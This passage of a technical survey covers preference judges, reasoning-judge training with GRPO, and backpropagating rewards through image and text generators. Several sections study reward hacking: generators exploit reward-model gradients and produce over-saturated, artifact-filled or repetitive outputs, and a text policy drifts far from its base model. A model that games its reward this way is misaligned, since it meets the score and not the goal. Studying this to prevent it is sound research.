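Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, estimate the gradient of the log-likelihood directly. Their judge writes an argument about each response separately and then gives a probability of "Yes" to the question whether the response is good. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are these probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, averaged over arguments, the loss is $-\log\frac{p_w}{p_w+p_l}$ and its gradient is

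$$-\frac{p_l}{p_w+p_l}\,\big(\nabla_\phi\log p_w - \nabla_\phi\log p_l\big).$$

The factor in front is the probability of the wrong choice, the same weight as in the Bradley–Terry loss. The method estimates each $\nabla_\phi\log p$ from four sampled arguments, weighting each by its share of the total "Yes" probability. Arguments with "Yes" probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing one estimate by another introduces some bias, which disappears as the number of samples grows.

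With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this judge was right on 70.4 percent of pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness and 85.4 percent of mathematics pairs. A judge trained with GRPO on right-or-wrong verdicts reached 64.7 and 53.7 percent, respectively. Without the weight in front, a smaller Llama judge's accuracy in mathematics fell from 81.6 to 62.1 percent, below the 77.2 percent of an ordinary reward model.

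The GRPO judge's near-chance score in mathematics isn't typical, though. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a judge on structured arguments, then applied GRPO, rewarding only the verdict. The GRPO stage raised the judge's average score on five benchmarks from 75.1 to 79.4 percent.

### A bonus that cancelled itself

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the largest study of the two kinds of judge, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They started with pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt, with votes showing which story readers liked more. They trained an answer-only judge with 32 billion weights on the votes and used it as the reference. It relabeled other story pairs, and they trained smaller judges, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, on those pairs.

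For a reasoning judge with 4 billion weights, they compared several training methods by agreement with the reference judge.

| Training | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0 |
| STaR | 60.7 |
| Imitating the arguments of a 32-billion-weight model | 64.7 |
| GRPO | 83.2 |

The GRPO reward was 1 for a right verdict, plus a bonus meant to make the judge consistent. The bonus added another 1 to every right verdict if most samples were right in both orders of the two stories. But it had no effect on training. Within a group, the samples all see the same order, so the bonus multiplies every reward by the same number $k$, which is 1 or 2. If $a_i$ is the plain reward, with group mean $\bar a$ and standard deviation $s$, then GRPO's advantage is

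$$\frac{k a_i - k\bar a}{k s} = \frac{a_i - \bar a}{s}.$$

With six right verdicts out of eight, for example, the right ones get an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73, whether the reward for a right verdict is 1 or 2. The factor of two cancels almost exactly, with a slight difference because GRPO adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The 83.2 percent therefore comes from the accuracy reward alone. Not dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the factor, but it would also double the updates on pairs the judge already handles well in both orders.

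### Accurate judges as teachers

The reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds to train policies with online DPO. The policy wrote two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the trainer discarded the pair if the two verdicts conflicted. The reference judge then compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings.

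The ranking of the judges largely reversed. Policies trained by answer-only judges had the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
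| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67 percent of comparisons. Each setting had one training run, so the intervals reflect only variation from resampling the comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for the other policies.

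A more accurate checkpoint of the same judge could also train a worse policy. In a separate test, a reasoning judge taken after 250 GRPO steps, with 79.2 percent agreement, trained a better policy than the same judge after 300 steps, with 82.3 percent. One reason may be that accuracy counts all errors equally, while their effects on the policy differ. In DPO, flipping a pair's label changes the gradient of the loss by $\beta\,\nabla_\theta\Delta_{\text{DPO}}$, where $\Delta_{\text{DPO}}$ is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so an error does more damage on some pairs than on others. The policy also produces new kinds of stories as it learns, so accuracy on stories written by people may be a poor predictor of the judge's later errors.

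The experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training policies. Raychev and colleagues trained the answer-only judges with cross-entropy and the reasoning judges with GRPO, so either difference could explain the result. The ranking also depends on a learned evaluator that matched the Reddit votes on only 79 percent of held-out pairs. The evaluator was also an answer-only Qwen model trained with cross-entropy, so it may make the same mistakes as the judges that ranked higher. A different, much larger Qwen model compared the best outputs of both kinds of policy in two settings and chose those from answer-only training in only 42 of 80 cases.

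High ratings also didn't guarantee varied writing. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion weights, 94 percent of the stories from the best answer-only checkpoint began with the same line.

### When the sampled verdicts agree

Uniform groups are especially common when training a judge, because there are only two possible verdicts. If a judge picks the same response 95 percent of the time, all the verdicts agree in about two-thirds of groups of eight samples. A right-or-wrong reward gives no gradient for these groups, and *What Broke & Why* points out that their share grows as the model improves.

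Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe a judge for English and Indian languages in which all samples chose the same side in 78 percent of groups. To keep learning from these groups, the researchers also rewarded calibration. The judge gives each response a helpfulness score and then ranks one above the other by a stated margin. Before some smaller adjustments, its reward is

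$$R = 4\cdot[\text{right side}] - 1.2\,H_{1.5}(d_r) - 0.6\,\big[H_1(d_1) + H_1(d_2)\big],$$

where $d_r$ is the error in the ranking and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the errors in the two helpfulness scores. The Huber loss $H_\delta(d)$ equals $d^2/2$ for errors up to $\delta$ and grows linearly beyond that, so one large error can't dominate.

Suppose two samples both choose the right side. One has every score correct and receives a reward of 4, while the other misses one helpfulness score by a point and receives 3.7. The rewards now differ, so there is a gradient. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of +0.15 and −0.15. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these into +1 and −1, as large as if one verdict had been right and the other wrong. Raj and colleagues therefore left out the division.

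The judge has 26 billion weights, about 4 billion of them active for each token. It scored 90.8 percent on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs, compared with 87.3 percent for a judge with 235 billion weights. Its new Indic preference labels came from Gemini Flash, and Raj and colleagues haven't checked the judge against the preferences of Indian-language speakers. The judge gives its verdict only after writing out its argument, so a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off some outputs before the verdict and lowered its score on another benchmark from 88.3 to 83.7 percent. In training, an unreadable verdict earned a reward of −8, less than any readable one.

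A policy trained with the judge as its reward gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark but lost 24 to 38 points on tasks that call for a short answer copied from a passage. It still found the answers about as often, but it had learned to give them in full sentences.

### Rewarding the argument as well as the verdict

A correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning, since guessing between two responses is right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques people wrote for the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26 percent of its correct verdicts, and a reasoning judge with 7 billion weights did so with 44 percent. Flawed reasoning with a correct result was very uncommon in mathematics, where a faulty solution rarely produces the right answer.

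Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that compares two responses on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. GRPO with a reward for the overall verdict raised the accuracy of that verdict from 72.8 to 74.9 percent, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The judge was increasingly fitting its reasons to its conclusion. They then added a reward for agreeing with a separate model that sees only one criterion at a time and never the overall verdict. With this reward and some guidance on choosing criteria, accuracy rose to 76.7 percent on the overall verdict and 65.8 percent on the individual criteria.

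Wang and colleagues instead reward resemblance to human critiques. A right verdict earns 1, plus a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as the human one, and a wrong verdict earns nothing. Because few datasets contain human critiques, a second model learns to predict the bonus for the remaining pairs. The benefit was modest. The judge's seven benchmark scores average 63.4 percent, compared with 61.6 percent without the bonus. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8, which doesn't match its own scores.)

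Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, extract more information from the same kind of critique. One model learns from human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points in these three categories, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

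A critique with three points matched, one missing and one incorrect has a quality score of $q = 6/9 \approx 0.67$. A right verdict receives a reward of $1+\lambda q$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the critique, and a wrong one receives 0. A group in which every verdict is right can still provide a gradient because the critiques differ in quality.

When every verdict in a group is wrong, the trainer picks one sample and prompts the judge to revise it. The prompt includes the list of key points and the judge's omissions and mistakes, but not the right verdict. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original sample, so the rewards in the group are no longer all the same. The revised text is off-policy because the judge generated it with extra information, so the trainer limits its weight in the update.

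Li and colleagues trained all the methods on the same mixture of 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven benchmarks.

| Judge training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| GRPO, verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| GRPO with Wang and colleagues' bonus | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this comparison, Wang and colleagues' bonus made almost no difference, while EnGRICH scored about three points higher than ordinary GRPO. The quality of the critique reward appears to determine whether it helps. When Li and colleagues stopped updating the model that lists the key points, the Gemma judge's average fell to 66.7 percent, slightly below GRPO with no critique reward.

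EnGRICH also trained a better policy than the verdict-only judge did. The researchers used each Gemma judge as the reward to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO. The policy's score on Arena-Hard rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-only judge and to 21.4 with EnGRICH. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the response follows explicit instructions, the verdict-only judge lowered the score from 84.8 to 83.7 percent and EnGRICH raised it to 87.1 percent. The IFEval gain is stronger evidence because Arena-Hard relies on another language model as the judge.

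## Backpropagating the reward through the generator

A reward model that computes a score directly is differentiable in its input, unlike a reasoning judge, whose sampled argument blocks backpropagation. Policy-gradient methods use only the score's value, but a pathwise gradient also uses the score's gradient with respect to the input. For a 512-by-512 color image, the score is one number, and its gradient has 786,432 entries, one for each color channel of each pixel. If the image is a smooth function of the generator's weights, backpropagation can continue from the pixels into those weights.

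Image diffusion models meet this condition. Language models don't, so researchers have to replace each token with something smooth during training.

### Through the sampling steps of an image model

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes part of it in each of several dozen steps, using the same neural network every time. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used a sampler that adds no noise after the start, so the prompt, the starting noise and the weights determine the finished image. Their method, DRaFT, scores the image with a reward model and backpropagates from the score through all 50 sampling steps.

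Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every network call, so 50 calls need a lot of memory. To reduce this, Clark and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They also used gradient checkpointing, which requires extra computation because it stores only the input to each sampling step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass.

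The length of the chain also affects the gradient itself. Suppose that an image is a single number $x$, and each step computes $x_{t-1} = a\,x_t + \theta$. After $T$ steps, the derivative of the final number with respect to the weight $\theta$ is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}.$$

With $a = 1.1$ and 50 steps, the sum is about 1,164, of which the first step contributes 107. In a real network, the factor varies between images and directions, so a few images can dominate an update. Clark and colleagues found that gradients exploded as the number of steps they backpropagated through increased.

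The truncated version, DRaFT-$K$, puts a stop-gradient before the last $K$ steps. In the toy example, the derivative is then 6.1 for $K = 5$ and 1 for $K = 1$. Truncation adds bias because it ignores how the weights affected the earlier steps. It can also change the gradient's direction. In the real model, the gradients for $K = 1$ and $K$ above 30 were nearly at right angles. Truncation still worked better than using the full gradient. The table gives the average score on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model trained on people's choices between images, after training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same reward.

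| Steps backpropagated | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.270 |
| 50 | 0.303 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 1, low-variance version | 0.354 |

DRaFT-1 computes its gradient from only the last sampling step, but training changes the whole process because the sampler uses the same weights in every step. Using the trained weights in only the last few steps had little visible effect on the images.

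The low-variance version, DRaFT-LV, gets more gradients from each finished image. It adds a little noise to the image, runs the last denoising step again, and adds the resulting reward gradient to the original one. With two repetitions, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 and needed only about 10 percent more computation, because generating the image already takes 50 network calls.

### How much faster backpropagation is

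Clark and colleagues compared DRaFT with DDPO, a policy-gradient method that treats each denoising step as a random action. The reward was a model's rating of an image's beauty from 1 to 10, and the prompts were the names of 45 animals. DDPO reached a rating of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. DRaFT maximized the same reward more than 200 times as fast.

The advantage was much smaller in a larger experiment. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 1.5 million prompts with 128 GPUs. They compared their own policy-gradient method with DRaFT and ReFL. ReFL stops sampling at a random late step, estimates the finished image in one jump, and backpropagates through that jump. The reward was ImageReward, another model of human preferences. The last column of the table gives each method's rank by human preference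 among five methods, two of which are not shown.

| Method | ImageReward, familiar kind of prompt | ImageReward, new kind of prompt | Training time (hours) | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.17 | 0.41 | – | – |
| ReFL | 1.29 | 0.83 | 6.9 | 4 |
| DRaFT | 0.82 | 0.63 | 8.4 | 3 |
| Policy gradient | 0.85 | 0.73 | 12.1 | 1 |

DRaFT was only 1.4 times as fast as the policy gradient in this experiment. Neither this figure nor the factor of 200 is a general measure of speed, because the factor of 200 refers to reward queries on a few simple prompts, and the two experiments used different base models, rewards and policy-gradient methods.

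ReFL had by far the highest reward but ranked fourth with human raters, and some of its images had too much detail and noise. Zhang and colleagues suggested that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradient. Their experiment didn't isolate this cause, because their own method also continued training on the original denoising task to prevent over-optimization.

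### Why the slope of a reward model can mislead

A reward model can give sensible scores and still have misleading slopes. Suppose that the quality of an image depends on a single number $x$, and the reward model computes

$$r(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x).$$

The second term is an error that never changes the score by more than 0.01. But the derivative of the reward is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which varies between −9 and 11. Following it exactly would often move $x$ in the wrong direction.

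If the generator adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to $x$, the pathwise and score-function estimators both average almost exactly 1, the true slope of quality. But a single pathwise estimate has a variance of about 50, while a score-function estimate with a good baseline has a variance of about 2, because it depends on the reward's values, which the ripple barely affects. So the usual rule that pathwise gradients have lower variance can fail for a learned reward.

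By the same calculation, if both methods use the same noisy sampler and the same reward, their average gradients are equal. They therefore have the same optimum, which reflects any errors in the reward model. Any differences in reward hacking in practice must come from how fast they approach that optimum, the noise in their gradients, truncation, or the constraints on the policy. DRaFT's sampler adds no noise during sampling, so it does less to smooth out small fluctuations in the reward.

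DRaFT's experiments showed that generators can exploit these slopes. When Clark and colleagues rewarded the model for getting an image classifier to label pictures of mice as cats, the mice kept most of their shape but gained cat-like textures. When they trained the model for beauty, it eventually produced nearly the same image for every prompt. Randomly switching off up to 95 percent of the reward model's units didn't prevent this, and a bonus for varied images made the images overly stylized.

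Training on one preference model also gave much smaller gains on another. DRaFT-1 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077 when it trained on HPSv2 and by 0.018 when it trained on PickScore, a similar model. Part of the difference may reflect real disagreement between the people whose choices trained the two models. Multiplying the added LoRA matrices by a number below 1 after training, which moves the generator partway back to its starting point, was a more effective restraint than early stopping or a KL penalty.

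### Flattening the reward

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking through gradients as an adversarial attack, in which a tiny change to an image greatly changes a network's output. They measure a reward model's sharpness by how far the score falls after a small step in the worst direction:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x) - r\Big(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\|\nabla_x r\|}\Big)\Big],$$

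where $\rho$ is the size of the step. For small steps, $S$ is approximately $\rho$ times the average length of the gradient. During DRaFT training with HPSv2 as the reward, higher sharpness went with lower scores from two other preference models. The correlation was −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. These are correlations within training, where many things change together, so they don't prove that sharpness caused the decline.

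The remedy computes the gradient at a slightly worse image and with slightly worse generator weights. A narrow peak in the reward then has less influence, because the score must also be high nearby. Kim and Sim tested this with AlignProp, another method that backpropagates through sampling. AlignProp alone raised the training reward from 23.6 to 24.9 but lowered the PickScore from 20.6 to 20.2. With the remedy, the training reward rose to 32.0 and the PickScore to 21.5.

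However, PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned from the same image-text network, so they may share errors. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images, but they describe this test as too small for firm conclusions.

### Policy gradients exploit rewards too

Reward hacking can still occur when training doesn't use the reward model's gradient. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image model with ordinary GRPO and HPSv2 scores. The score kept rising, but image quality collapsed around step 160, with heavily over-saturated colors. Replacing the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons prevented the collapse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models learned to produce unrealistic images full of artifacts with many different rewards. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists several remedies, including a penalty for assigning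 low probability to real training images, which discourages the model from forgetting them.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) supports using direct gradients. It reports visible changes in the FLUX image model within 30 training steps, compared with more than 100 for GRPO. Its method limits over-optimization by also backpropagating a negative reward signal, without a reference model or a KL penalty. The two methods use different amounts of compute per step, so the step counts alone don't show which needs less compute overall.

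*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) made a closer comparison of PPO and truncated backpropagation by giving both the same reward, starting weights and training budget. The task was to train a generator to produce good images in far fewer steps than the original generator. The reward measured how similar the two generators' images were, according to either one image encoder (CLIP) or four. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better.

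| Dataset and reward | No training | Backpropagation | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one encoder | 35.0 | 21.7 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet, four encoders | 35.0 | 19.8 | 18.6 |
| COCO, one encoder | 31.5 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| COCO, four encoders | 31.5 | 29.6 | 26.4 |

PPO did better in all four cases. On ImageNet, its results varied by 1.6 to 2.0 points between runs, so the smaller gap there could be due to chance. The gaps on COCO are clearer. The reward didn't come from human preferences. The backpropagation runs also used a sampler without added noise, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the estimator. PPO also exploited the reward when Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained beyond the fixed budget.

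### Separating the reward's gradient from the sampling chain

McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, tested separately whether the trouble comes from the reward model's gradient or from sending it back through the sampling steps. Their own method needs neither. It generates two images from the same starting noise, with slight random variations along the way, and computes

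$$\Delta R\,\Delta x,$$

where $\Delta x$ is the difference between the images and $\Delta R$ is the difference between their rewards. This product always points toward the better image. For small differences, $\Delta R \approx \nabla R\cdot\Delta x$, so if the variations have no preferred direction, the product averages to a multiple of the reward's gradient. Training then pushes the model's prediction at every sampling step in this direction. It relies on the assumption that a change made midway through sampling leads to a similar change in the finished image.

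The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward that combined PickScore and a vision-language model's judgment of whether the image matched the prompt, then measured prompt matching with a separate benchmark. Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO for image models like Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Source of the update | Score after 200 rounds | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 71.06 | 79.56 |
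| Image differences | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| Reward model's gradient at the finished image | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| The same gradient, backpropagated through sampling | 66.69 | 68.78 |

Using the reward model's exact gradient made little difference, which is evidence that access to it is not harmful in itself. Backpropagating the gradient through the sampling steps lowered the best score by 15 points. That variant computed every step's update this way, whereas DRaFT worked best using only the last few steps. The benchmark measures prompt matching, so it could also miss some forms of reward hacking.

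The image-difference method reached a given reward 19 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in GPU-hours, or 5 times as fast when both used fewer sampling steps in training. Flow-GRPO's images also developed grid-like artifacts after long training, which McAllister and colleagues never saw with their own method. Since the method requires only a choice of the better image in each pair, one of the researchers took the reward model's place and judged 3,200 pairs over about four hours. The images changed visibly over 50 rounds of training, but the team didn't have independent raters evaluate them.

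### A smooth substitute for a token

In a language model, the obstacle comes earlier, because the sampled token doesn't change smoothly with the weights. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation replaces the token with a weighted blend of all tokens. Let $\ell_i$ be the logit of token $i$. For each token, draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the Gumbel noise $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$. The token with the largest $\ell_i + g_i$ is then an exact sample from the model's probabilities. The relaxation replaces "the largest" with a softmax:

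$$\tilde y_i = \frac{e^{(\ell_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\ell_j+g_j)/\tau}}.$$

The noise doesn't depend on the weights, so $\tilde y$ is a smooth function of the logits. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the blend is spread. Suppose a model has only three tokens, "fine", "great" and "awful", and their noise values are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.4.

| Token | Probability | Logit plus noise | Blend, τ = 2 | Blend, τ = 1 | Blend, τ = 0.1 |
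|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.5 | −0.49 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| great | 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| awful | 0.2 | −2.01 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

When the sampled token is "great", the blend is almost entirely that token at a low temperature, but at a high temperature it becomes a mixture of tokens, which could never appear in actual text.

The bias arises because the reward model receives the blend as an average of token vectors. Suppose that each vector is a single number $e$, with −1 for "awful", 0 for "fine" and 1 for "great", and that the reward model computes $r(e) = 0.2 + 0.5e + 0.3e^2$. The three tokens then score 0, 0.2 and 1. A blend of half "awful" and half "great" has a vector of 0, the same as "fine", so it scores 0.2. Choosing one of the two words at random would give an average reward of 0.5. The generator therefore learns to maximize the reward of blends rather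 than the average reward of sampled text.

The straight-through estimator avoids scoring blends. It uses

$$y = y_{\text{hard}} - \text{stop\_gradient}(\tilde y) + \tilde y,$$

where $y_{\text{hard}}$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. The last two terms cancel in value, so the reward model reads a real token. In the backward pass, only $\tilde y$ has a derivative, so the gradient flows through the blend.

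The straight-through estimator computes the correct reward value, but its derivative is still biased. At "great", the slope of the reward model is $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$. At $\tau = 1$, this draw gives gradients of 0.32 for the logit of "great", −0.19 for "fine" and −0.13 for "awful". The true gradients of the expected reward are 0.18, −0.10 and −0.08, so the direction is good in this case. But at "awful" the slope is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$. If the model samples that word, the gradient implies that "great" would score lower, although it would score higher by 1. This error occurs because backpropagation extrapolates linearly from the sampled token, while the reward model is nonlinear.

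Lowering the temperature removes the bias of the plain relaxation but increases its variance. It doesn't always remove the bias of the straight-through version. As $\tau$ approaches zero, that version estimates the reward difference between two tokens by averaging the slopes at the two tokens and multiplying by the distance between their vectors. This is exact for the quadratic reward above. But suppose a reward model is saturated, with a slope of zero at both "great" and "awful". If those are the only likely tokens, the estimated gradient is zero, however different their scores are.

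### GRADE's test on film reviews

*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applied both versions to Qwen3-4B. The model had to continue the opening of a film review positively. It took the blend or straight-through token from each position as input for the next, and a sentiment classifier, serving as the reward model, scored the finished text. Each method trained for 250 steps with 16 samples per step.

| Method | Test reward | Reported gradient variance |
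|---|---|---|
| Plain relaxation | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| Straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| PPO | 0.510 | – |

Nel states as a proposition that, under mild conditions on the reward, the relaxed gradient never has higher variance than the policy gradient. The results contradict this. The plain relaxation had more than a thousand times the variance of REINFORCE, and its gradients sometimes exploded during training.

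The proposition also fails with a single weight. In the earlier two-response example, where the policy picks the rewarded response A with probability 0.1, the one-sample score-function estimate has a variance of 0.073. If the relaxed reward is simply the weight on A in the blend, the pathwise estimate is $\tilde y_A(1-\tilde y_A)/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.1$, its variance is about 0.14, roughly twice as high, and it grows without limit as the temperature falls. Nel's proof is only a sketch that relies on the usual advantage of pathwise gradients. The paper's next proposition, that their variance increases as the temperature falls, is correct.

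The straight-through version's low value of 0.003 is also weaker evidence than it appears. These figures are variances according to the table's heading but standard deviations according to the text. Multiplying every gradient by a small constant would lower either one without making the gradient's direction more reliable. A fair comparison would divide the noise by the length of the average gradient, as Wei and colleagues did when they compared PPO with GRPO.

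### What the higher reward measures

Nel kept the test reviews separate from those used to train the reward model and the policy. But the test reward came from the same classifier whose score the policy had been trained to maximize, and no person or second model judged the texts. The result therefore shows that the policy generalized to new prompts, but not whether its reviews were better.

The straight-through policy may have hacked the reward, because it ended with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 from its starting model, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. The training objective for both methods subtracts 0.1 times the divergence. If the reported divergence is the one in that objective, the straight-through policy's penalty is about 1.0 to 1.2, far more than its reward advantage of 0.146, so REINFORCE did better on the full objective.

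The straight-through policy's test reward was higher than its best validation reward. Nel interprets this as good generalization, but a simpler explanation is that the tested policy had trained for longer, since validation took place every 100 steps and the final test after step 250.

The baselines were probably weak. Nel reports one PPO configuration and no search over its settings, and all methods shared the same learning rate. PPO also used a discount factor of 0.99 instead of the usual 1, which reduces the final reward's contribution to the first of 64 tokens by nearly half. Nel did not compare the method with RLOO or GRPO. The significance tests compared rewards from the last fifth of training, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between repeated runs. REINFORCE took about one hour and the straight-through version about two, so REINFORCE could have trained for about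 twice as many steps with equal computing time.

Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps. Training stopped after 250 steps, when the temperature had fallen only to about 1.8, so the experiment provides little evidence about colder blends. The plain relaxation's reward stayed near 0.35 during training but was 0.590 in the test, where the model generated real tokens. The classifier probably scored blends quite differently from text, the same bias as in the three-token example.

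### What this route requires for text

The texts in the experiment were at most 64 tokens long. Each blend depends on the blends before it, so backpropagation must pass through a chain of network calls, as in an image model's sampling process. DRaFT's results suffered when backpropagation passed through more than about 10 steps, and a typical assistant answer has hundreds of tokens. Truncating the chain would save memory but ignore how an early token affects later ones. Nel reduced memory use by blending only the 256 most likely tokens at each position and by recomputing intermediate results.

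The generator and the reward model must also share a vocabulary. A blend is a list of weights for numbered tokens, and the reward model multiplies those weights by its own table of token vectors, so token 500 must be the same piece of text in both models. Nel met this condition by building the classifier from Qwen3-4B as well. To use a better reward model from another family, a developer would need a differentiable way to convert between the two vocabularies.

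The reward must have a useful gradient, which rules out human votes, unit tests and judges that sample their reasoning. A judge that answers without reasoning first can still work if the reward uses its probability of answering "Yes" instead of a sampled answer. McAllister and colleagues computed part of their image reward this way, so they could backpropagate through it. Some other rewards can be made differentiable. For example, Clark and colleagues reimplemented JPEG compression with differentiable operations to train an image model to produce images that compress easily.

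*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) also uses reward gradients, but to adjust a diffusion language model's logits during generation, leaving its weights unchanged. It identifies the same two sources of error. A soft blend drifts away from every real token as the model's predictions become less certain, and the straight-through estimator evaluates the reward at one vector but sends the gradient through another. In the three-token example, the distance between those vectors is 0.02 at $\tau = 0.1$, 0.53 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.72 at $\tau = 2$, which is close to the temperature at which Nel trained.

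## Estimating gradients by perturbing the weights

Evolution strategies are a zeroth-order method, so they avoid backpropagation and the memory it needs. The trainer adds random noise to the policy's weights, has each altered model answer the prompts, and moves the weights toward the altered versions that scored well. The reward can come from a person, a unit test or a judge that samples its reasoning.

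### The smoothed objective

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average reward of a model with weights $\theta$ on a batch of prompts. As a function of the weights, $R$ can be flat in some places and jump in others. Evolution strategies maximize its average over a neighborhood:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim N(0,I)}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big].$$

The vector $\varepsilon$ holds one standard normal number for each weight, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The perturbed weights $w = \theta+\sigma\varepsilon$ have a normal distribution centered on $\theta$, so the score-function estimator applies with $w$ in place of a sampled response. The log-density of $w$ is $-\|w-\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $(w-\theta)/\sigma^2 = \varepsilon/\sigma$. Therefore

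$$\nabla_\theta J_\sigma = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

In practice the trainer draws $N$ noise vectors, subtracts the mean of the $N$ rewards and divides by their standard deviation to get $Z_i$, and updates

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N Z_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where the step size $\alpha$ absorbs the factor $1/\sigma$. This is GRPO's normalization, applied to a group of models instead of a group of responses.

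Suppose a policy has one weight and writes response A (reward 1) if the weight is positive and B (reward 0) otherwise. At $\theta = -0.5$, a tiny change in the weight doesn't change the response, so the derivative of $R$ is zero. With $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed objective is the probability that $-0.5+\varepsilon$ is positive, which is 0.309, and its derivative is 0.352. Noise values of 0.8 and −0.4 give perturbed weights of 0.3 and −0.9, and only the first earns the reward. The plain estimate is $(1\times0.8 + 0\times(-0.4))/2 = 0.4$. Normalizing the rewards to +1 and −1 gives $(0.8+0.4)/2 = 0.6$, and a step along either estimate raises the weight.

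With two perturbations, normalization turns the rewards into +1 and −1 however small the difference between them, unless they tie. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that two perturbations were enough to improve capable models on right-or-wrong rewards without this normalization, but that training collapsed or made the models worse when it was used.

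The smoothed objective can have a different optimum from the original one, because it favors weights whose neighbors also earn high rewards. If the single weight earned a reward of 1 only within $0.1\sigma$ of some value and 0 elsewhere, the smoothed reward at that value would be 0.08.

### Long responses and large models

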